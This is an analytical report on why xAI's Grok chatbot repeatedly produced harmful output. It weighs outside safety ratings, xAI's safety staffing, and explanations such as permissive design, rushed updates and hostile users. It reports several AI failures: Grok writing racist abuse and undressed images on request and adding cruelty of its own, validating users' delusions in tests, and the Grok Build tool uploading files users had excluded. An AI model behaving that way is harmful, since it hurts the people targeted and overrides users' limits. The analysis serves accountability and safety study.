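The most relevant comparison comes from the Anti-Defamation League, a US organization that campaigns against antisemitism. In January 2026 it published the results of more than 25,000 chats it had held with six chatbots in the second half of 2025. It scored them out of 100 on how well they recognized and countered anti-Jewish, anti-Zionist and extremist claims. Anthropic's Claude came first with 80, and Grok came last with 21.

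A gap that large probably reflects a real difference, but the test does not directly measure what happened in March. The League tested how well chatbots push back against hateful claims, whereas X users asked @grok to write abuse. Some people also dispute the League's view of when criticism of Zionism becomes antisemitic, though that objection applies less to its anti-Jewish and extremist categories. The tests also predate the release of Grok 4.20.

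Reuters found a similar pattern in its image tests of January 2026, where Grok usually complied and its rivals always declined. Grok did worst in both comparisons, although they used different methods and subjects.

Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that reviews media for families, assessed Grok's risks to children and teenagers in its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026). It found that without the Kids Mode setting, Grok gave users adult content "with few restrictions". It also called Grok's handling of mental health dangerous, because the chatbot could reinforce harmful thinking.

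Grok 4.1 was xAI's current model when Common Sense Media published its assessment in January. xAI's own audit later found that Grok 4.1 went along with users' delusions in 8% of test scenarios, compared with 2% for Grok 4.20. If the audit is sound, within a few months xAI had made progress on one of the problems Common Sense Media raised, though validating delusions is only one way a chatbot can handle mental health badly.

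The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades companies instead of chatbots. A panel of reviewers assessed developers in six areas, including risk assessment and governance. Anthropic got the highest overall grade and led in every area except risk assessment, where OpenAI led. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh. It received a failing grade, as did China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral.

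xAI fell in rank partly because Meta rose from sixth place to fourth. xAI's failing grade is more informative because it doesn't depend on how many competitors improved. However, the index grades what companies disclose and how they organize safety work, so it doesn't measure how often their chatbots produce hate speech.

Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* assesses disclosure in more detail by comparing xAI's documents with a list of specific questions. It found, for example, that xAI gave some information about the role of people's conversations in training but did not directly answer the question. This matters more for Grok than for most chatbots because its users' conversations include many public arguments on X.

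xAI was more open than most of its rivals only in publishing its system prompts, which Anthropic also does for its chat products. xAI lost much of this advantage when it stopped updating the published prompts in November 2025.

No known study has compared how @grok and rival chatbots respond to the same requests for racist abuse in a public thread. A fair comparison would be difficult because ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have no equivalent account that answers millions of strangers on a social network. Some of Grok's poor reputation may come from this exposure, since journalists seldom see insults from private ChatGPT conversations. The tests by Reuters and the Anti-Defamation League are less affected by this difference because both organizations gave Grok and its rivals similar requests, and Grok still performed worst.

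### Safety staff

xAI is not known to have published how many people work on safety or what power they have to stop a release. Its 2025 frameworks refer to "risk owners", employees who are responsible for particular risks, but do not name them or describe their authority. They also promise that staff can report breaches of the framework anonymously and without retaliation.

Most of what outsiders know about xAI's safety practices comes from former employees. CNN reported in January 2026 that xAI's safety team was small compared with its competitors', and that three people working on safety and model behavior had announced their departures in the weeks before the image scandal. An unnamed source told CNN that Musk had long been unhappy about what he saw as excessive censorship of Grok.

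In February, former employees also criticized xAI for weakening its safety measures and said that Musk had encouraged this, according to OECD's *xAI's Grok Chatbot Generates Harmful Content Amid Lax Safety Controls* (2026), an AI-generated summary of news reports. Musk answered such criticism by saying that safety was everyone's job at the company, not the job of a separate department.

These accounts deserve some weight because they come from people who could see how the company worked, and they fit Musk's public complaints about cautious chatbots. But former employees may have grievances, and the summary doesn't name them or identify a specific safeguard that xAI removed. Three departures would mean little at a large company but more if the team was as small as CNN reported, which xAI could settle by publishing the team's size.

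Musk's answer has some merit, since engineers who build a product should not leave its safety to someone else. But under this arrangement, nobody may have both the time to look for safety problems and the authority to delay a launch. xAI says on its safety page that it "actively" hires safety researchers, so it evidently sees a need for specialists.

### The White House accord

SpaceX signed voluntary safety commitments with President Trump on 29 September 2026, along with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. Reuters reported on 3 December that the White House had given all six companies until 31 December to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. SpaceX owns xAI, so its commitments should cover Grok.

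By early December SpaceX was not known to have named an auditor or announced a new safety team. It still had several weeks before the deadline, and it may have made arrangements without publicizing them. The commitments are voluntary, so it is unclear what would happen if a company missed the deadline.

An outside auditor could examine what reviewers have had to guess at, such as whether xAI follows its own framework, who approves a release and which filters apply on X. But if SpaceX's auditor checks only the risks in xAI's current framework, the audit could go well without covering the kind of posts that @grok published in March. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring an auditor.

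## What explains the recurrence?

Grok's permissive design and weak checks before release probably explain most of the recurrence, though neither fits every episode. Hostile users also contributed, and the immediate causes differed between episodes. These explanations call for different remedies. Stricter review of prompt changes, for example, would do little if the chatbot's makers want it to be rude.

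### A chatbot built to refuse less

xAI has wanted Grok to answer what other chatbots refuse ever since its launch, and its promoters treated vulgarity on request as a selling point. An X employee shared an early example in which a user asked Grok to say, in a vulgar way, when it is appropriate to listen to Christmas music. Grok answered "whenever the hell you want" and suggested that anyone who disagreed do something obscene with a candy cane. In March 2026 users made much the same kind of request, but about football disasters and religion.

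Its image generator was also permissive from the start. In August 2024 a journalist at The Verge used it to make pictures of named politicians, terrorism and drug use, and said it rejected only a request for a naked woman.

If permissiveness is the main cause, plain requests should be enough to produce offensive output, Grok should comply where its rivals refuse, and the company should be slow to see a fault. The image scandal matches all three predictions. *Grok, 'Censorship,' & the Collapse of Accountability* (DiResta and Szóka, 2026) describes Grok's undressed images as far more explicit than those available from the average accessible model. The March 2026 posts also fit fairly well, since users asked openly for abuse while Musk was enjoying Grok's roasts, but nobody is known to have sent the same requests to other chatbots.

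A general design choice explains the July 2025 incident less well. Grok's praise of Hitler began suddenly after a software update, and the private version reportedly stayed normal, whereas a general design choice should have affected every version all along. Even so, someone at xAI had presumably chosen to write the line telling Grok not to be afraid to offend, which the company later restored by accident.

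xAI has not been permissive about everything. After Grok gave false information about the 2024 US presidential election, several states' top election officials asked for a change, and the company made Grok direct users with election questions to vote.gov. By its own tests, it also has a clear lead over rivals in refusing requests for help with hacking. It can evidently restrict Grok when it wants to. This doesn't mean that anyone at xAI wanted Grok to abuse Muslims, because a company can decide that its chatbot should rarely refuse without thinking through what people will ask for.

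### Changes that went live too soon

The failures may have recurred more because xAI rushed than because of its taste in humor. If xAI changes Grok faster than it can test the changes, failures should begin soon after a change, stop when the company reverses it, and affect only the product that received it.

The July 2025 failure fits this explanation almost perfectly, and the unapproved prompt changes of February and May also fit. Babuschkin said that code review had not caught the February instruction, so xAI already had some form of review before it promised more in May.

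A later fault in a different product supports the same explanation. In July 2026 the researcher Tinh Dang reported that Grok Build, xAI's coding tool, was uploading users' entire code repositories to the company. The uploads included files users had told the tool not to open, and continued even when users had switched off the "Improve the model" setting. xAI stopped the uploads the same day by changing a server setting. No troll provoked the fault, and it had nothing to do with jokes or free speech. But other companies release faulty software too, and one example can't establish that xAI does so more often.

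Haste is a less convincing explanation for the images. People had been able to edit photos with Grok for nine months before the craze, and requests to undress people were already rising when X added its "edit image" button. More testing would also have revealed little to xAI beyond what journalists had reported in May.

Nobody has reported a faulty update that would explain the March 2026 posts. Grok 4.20 had come out in February, but the timing is only weak evidence that it was to blame. xAI releases models so often that about half of the days between mid-November 2025 and late October 2026 fell within a month after the release of a new main model.

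At the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's hearing on 24 March, the MP Allison Gardner appears to have asked Fernández whether the company had ever red-teamed Grok, meaning had testers deliberately try to make it misbehave. (The transcript, *Follow-up on Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms inquiry* (2026), has "read Team Grok".) Fernández referred her to xAI's model cards and risk framework, and she replied, "But it did not work though, did it?" The cards describe adversarial tests, but none of @grok in a public thread.

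### A safety team with too few people or too little power

A weak safety team would leave known risks open, learn about failures from outsiders and act mainly under pressure. All of this happened with the images. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes that X announced technical restrictions only after the UK government pressed it to act. In March 2026, X again removed posts that outsiders had flagged.

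X may also have known too little about whether its restrictions worked. When Emily Darlington asked at the 24 March hearing whether people outside the UK could still use Grok to undress women, Fernández said X had disabled this worldwide. Yet Fontana and colleagues confirmed new cases throughout a five-week period that ended three days after he spoke. He may have meant something narrower, or X may not have noticed that people were getting around the ban.

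Authority may matter more than staff numbers. Kit Malthouse pressed Fernández on who ultimately decides X's policies. Fernández mentioned the company's safety and engineering leaders, then said, "I think we all understand who the owner of the company is." He agreed that Musk was directly involved in the policies, "as any leader of a company would be". Fernández was talking about X's rules, not how xAI trains Grok, but Musk controls both companies. Musk had publicly enjoyed both the bikini edits and the vulgar roasts, so an employee who wanted to stop either would probably have had to disagree with him.

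Blaming a weak safety team explains too little, because almost any failure fits. A slow response could be put down to too few staff, and a quick but narrow one to too little authority. Better evidence would be a record of managers overruling employees who had warned about a particular release. The closest public evidence is an unnamed source's account to CNN of Musk's dislike of restrictions on Grok.

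A general shortage of staff also can't explain why xAI has done well on hacking. When Grok 3 was asked which American it would execute and named Musk or Donald Trump, xAI changed the system prompt. This suggests the company had people who could deal with a fault it considered important.

### Users who set out to provoke it

Any chatbot that answers strangers in public will attract people who want to make it say something awful. Microsoft discovered this in March 2016 with Tay, a Twitter chatbot that imitated a 19-year-old American girl. The company presented it as "The AI with zero chill". Users fed Tay racist and sexist phrases, often by telling it to repeat what they wrote. Tay also produced some abuse without copying it, such as answering "It was made up" when someone asked whether the Holocaust had happened.

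Microsoft took Tay offline within 16 hours, after it had posted more than 96,000 tweets, and blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people". Some evidence supports blaming the users. Xiaoice, a similar Microsoft chatbot in China, had held more than 40 million conversations, apparently without a major incident, although China's controls on speech may have helped.

Microsoft apologized two days after launching Tay and said it would bring the chatbot back only when it could better anticipate malicious users. It accidentally put Tay back online during a test on 30 March and quickly removed it. Microsoft released a successor, Zo, that December.

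xAI also switched off @grok after 16 hours in July 2025. It then brought the account back, and it is not known to have switched it off in March 2026, when users collected vulgar posts for days. Tay was an experiment, so Microsoft had less to lose than X, which has built Grok into its site. But a temporary shutdown was possible. X had briefly suspended @grok in August 2025, in what Musk called "just a dumb error".

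Hostile users do not appear to be the main cause, because Grok also failed when people asked ordinary questions, and it failed more often than other chatbots that received the same requests. In May 2025, it answered a question about a baseball player's salary with remarks about farm murders. In July, it made the comment about a Jewish surname before the trolls arrived. In Reuters' image tests, Grok accepted most requests, while three rivals declined all of them.

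March 2026 fits this explanation best, because all the known posts followed requests for abuse. But Grok seems to have added some of the cruelty itself. TechRadar's *Elon Musk’s Grok sparks outrage with vulgar posts* describes a request for a vulgar attack on Manchester United, which Grok answered with a reference to the Munich air disaster. Harris describes a Celtic-branded account asking Grok to be vulgar about Rangers and getting a post about the deaths at Ibrox. Neither report gives the full request, but by their accounts Grok, not the user, brought up the disaster.

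### Separate faults that only look like a series

The episodes may have less in common than a reader of the headlines would think. An accidental update set off the Hitler posts, while the sexualized images came from a feature that worked as designed. Any company that releases software this often and publishes millions of replies a week will have several embarrassing failures, and journalists will mention the old ones whenever a new one occurs.

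xAI's fixes give this explanation some support. No further unapproved prompt change is known after May 2025, and Grok is not known to have praised Hitler on the same scale after July. If one underlying fault had caused everything, the same failures should have kept coming back.

The months since March 2026 provide a little more evidence about the cause. No later wave of abuse on X like the one in March is known, although permissive settings and hostile users should have produced more. xAI may have quietly changed something, or users and journalists may have lost interest.

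However, different triggers can expose the same weakness. In July 2025 Musk said Grok had been "too eager to please". Four months later, the technology site Gizmodo called Grok 4.1 more "eager to please", though it was describing the model's conversational manner, not a tendency to write abuse. Grok complied too readily with plain requests for both the images and the March posts.

| Explanation | July 2025 | Sexualized images | March 2026 |
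|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive design | Partly: the old instructions encouraged offense, but the outburst was sudden | Well: plain requests worked, and rivals refused them | Well: users asked openly, though nobody tested rivals |
| Too little testing | Well: an update set it off | Partly: the button was new, but the feature was not | Poorly: no faulty update is known |
| Weak safety team | Partly: xAI took hours to react | Well: warnings came months earlier | Partly: outsiders flagged the posts |
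| Hostile users | Partly: trolls made it worse but did not start it | Partly: users asked, but rivals refused | Well: all known posts followed requests |
| Separate faults | Well: a specific update | Partly: a new kind of harm, but another failure to refuse | Partly: no known update, but the same readiness to comply |

A combination of explanations fits better than any single one. xAI built a chatbot that seldom refused offensive requests and let it post publicly with too little checking. A bad update or a new trend among users could then make its worst output public within minutes. Weak safety work is the most likely reason this lasted so long, though it is also the cause outsiders can see least.

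### The case for a permissive chatbot

Musk's main defense of Grok is that its critics want censorship. According to Fortune (2026), he called the British government "fascist" in January 2026, when ministers raised the possibility of blocking X over the images. The insult was excessive, but the concern behind it has some merit. A government that can threaten to block a social network over its chatbot can also pressure a platform where people criticize that government. Turkey's action over insults to its president showed that officials may use such powers to protect politicians.

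The free-speech argument is weak for images. DiResta and Szóka argue that free-speech rhetoric obscured ethical responsibility for real harm, and it is hard to see what opinion Grok would suppress by refusing to undress a stranger in a photo. The argument is stronger for text, because British law protects ridicule of religion, and a filter that blocked every insult to Islam or Hinduism would also block some legitimate satire. But xAI would not silence anyone by having Grok refuse to write an insult, since users could still write it themselves.

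Musk also argued that Grok was not unusual. STV News' *Musk claims outcry over Grok deepfakes is an 'excuse for censorship'* reports that he pointed to claims about other AI programs making images of women, but the article describes those images as non-sexualized. Even if another program made a bikini picture, it would not usually post it under the woman's own photo.

Users are responsible for what they request, but that doesn't make xAI less responsible. The company gave them fluent abuse within seconds, so they did not have to write it or put their names to it.

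The best argument for permissiveness is that chatbots can refuse too much. A novelist may need a racist character to sound like one, and a historian may need help analyzing propaganda. When Musk shared Grok's instructions for making cocaine, he said people could find the same information with an ordinary web search. If so, a refusal would have achieved little. Many people also enjoyed Grok's roasts of powerful people such as Musk.

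Most of these benefits don't require Grok to post in public. The novelist can get help in a private chat, without the character's speech appearing under a stranger's post. xAI could therefore give @grok stricter rules than the private chatbot. This would not deal with private images of real people, which can be harmful wherever someone makes them.

Grok also looks worse than a private chatbot with the same faults because its replies are public, so it would be unfair to compare it with ChatGPT by counting news stories about their failures.

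But X chose to make the replies public, and it could check the ones that spread. TikTok's witness told the Foreign Affairs Committee on 9 March that the company moderates a video again when it reaches a threshold such as 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 views (*Disinformation diplomacy*, 2026). Half of @grok's replies got 20 or fewer views in 2025, so a similar rule would leave X with far fewer posts to review. The rule would not help someone Grok had insulted in front of a small audience.

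At the same hearing, Fernández described X as a global town square and "sometimes the local pub, where a lot of banter and discussion happens". The comparison is reasonable for two football fans insulting each other, but less so for insults from the platform's own chatbot.

### Did the failures cost xAI anything?

The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the US government, reportedly canceled a contract to give its own employees access to Grok because of the Hitler posts. But in the same month, xAI announced "Grok for Government" and a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also received Pentagon contracts. A separate GSA agreement lets federal agencies use Grok for unclassified work until March 2027 for 42 cents.

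The image scandal did not deter the Pentagon either. On 12 January 2026, the day Ofcom opened its investigation of X, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the military would add Grok to its classified and unclassified networks. Speaking at SpaceX's headquarters, he promised that the military's AI systems would operate "without ideological constraints" and would not be "woke". Court filings in June revealed that the military had used a government version of Grok in operations against Iran. In August the Pentagon added Grok to GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform.

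These deals don't show that officials approved of the images or the racist posts. A government version of Grok may have different safeguards, and officials could reasonably decide that @grok's behavior on X had little to do with their needs. xAI may also receive less than a contract's maximum value. Still, Hegseth praised AI in much the same terms Musk used to advertise Grok, so xAI had little reason to think this customer wanted a more cautious chatbot.

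The incentives on X were mixed. The paywall on image generation limited misuse, but it also let the company earn money from people who still misused the feature. Liz Kendall, the UK technology secretary, called this "monetizing abuse", according to Crowell & Moring. Fernández told MPs that X penalizes misleading posts by not paying human users for any post that receives a community note, a comment from other users that adds context. That penalty would have little effect on @grok, because its operator has the same owner as X.

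The failures did have consequences. Three countries blocked Grok for a few weeks, and the investigations and lawsuits must have taken up time and money. New lawsuits have followed, including two proposed class actions filed in Illinois in October 2026, which allege that Grok analyzed the facial geometry of people in uploaded photos without the written consent that state law requires. A large fine or court award could make xAI more cautious. But by early December 2026, neither Ofcom nor the European Commission had fined X over Grok, and the US government was using the chatbot more widely than before the Hitler posts.

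### How much can a few episodes show?

There were only seven or eight known episodes between February 2025 and March 2026, depending on how they are grouped. With so few, one can find some support for almost any of the five explanations, and a single new internal document could change which looks best. Only the July 2025 failure has a detailed official explanation, and it comes from the company whose conduct is in question.

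News coverage can also make the evidence seem stronger than it is. Much of the wording in Elliott's *Elon Musk’s Grok blasted for 'sickening' racist rants in 'vulgar' X trend*, an article for the radio station LBC, matches Sky's report, including the phrase "racist vitriol", so its description of "streams of public posts" may not be a fresh observation. A dozen articles about the March posts may therefore depend on what a few reporters saw.

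A list of public failures will always make a chatbot's safeguards look useless, because it includes only the posts that got past all of them. This would be true even of a very well-run chatbot that made one mistake in a billion replies. People got past Grok's safeguards with plain requests, and the failures went on for hours or days, which is stronger evidence that the safeguards were weak.

Nobody outside the companies knows how many harmful replies @grok writes per million, but researchers with enough access to X could estimate it. If they took 30,000 replies at random and found no hateful ones, they could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about one in 10,000. At Grok's 2025 volume, that would still allow up to 440 hateful replies a week. A random sample would also contain few requests for abuse, so researchers would learn little about how @grok responds to them.
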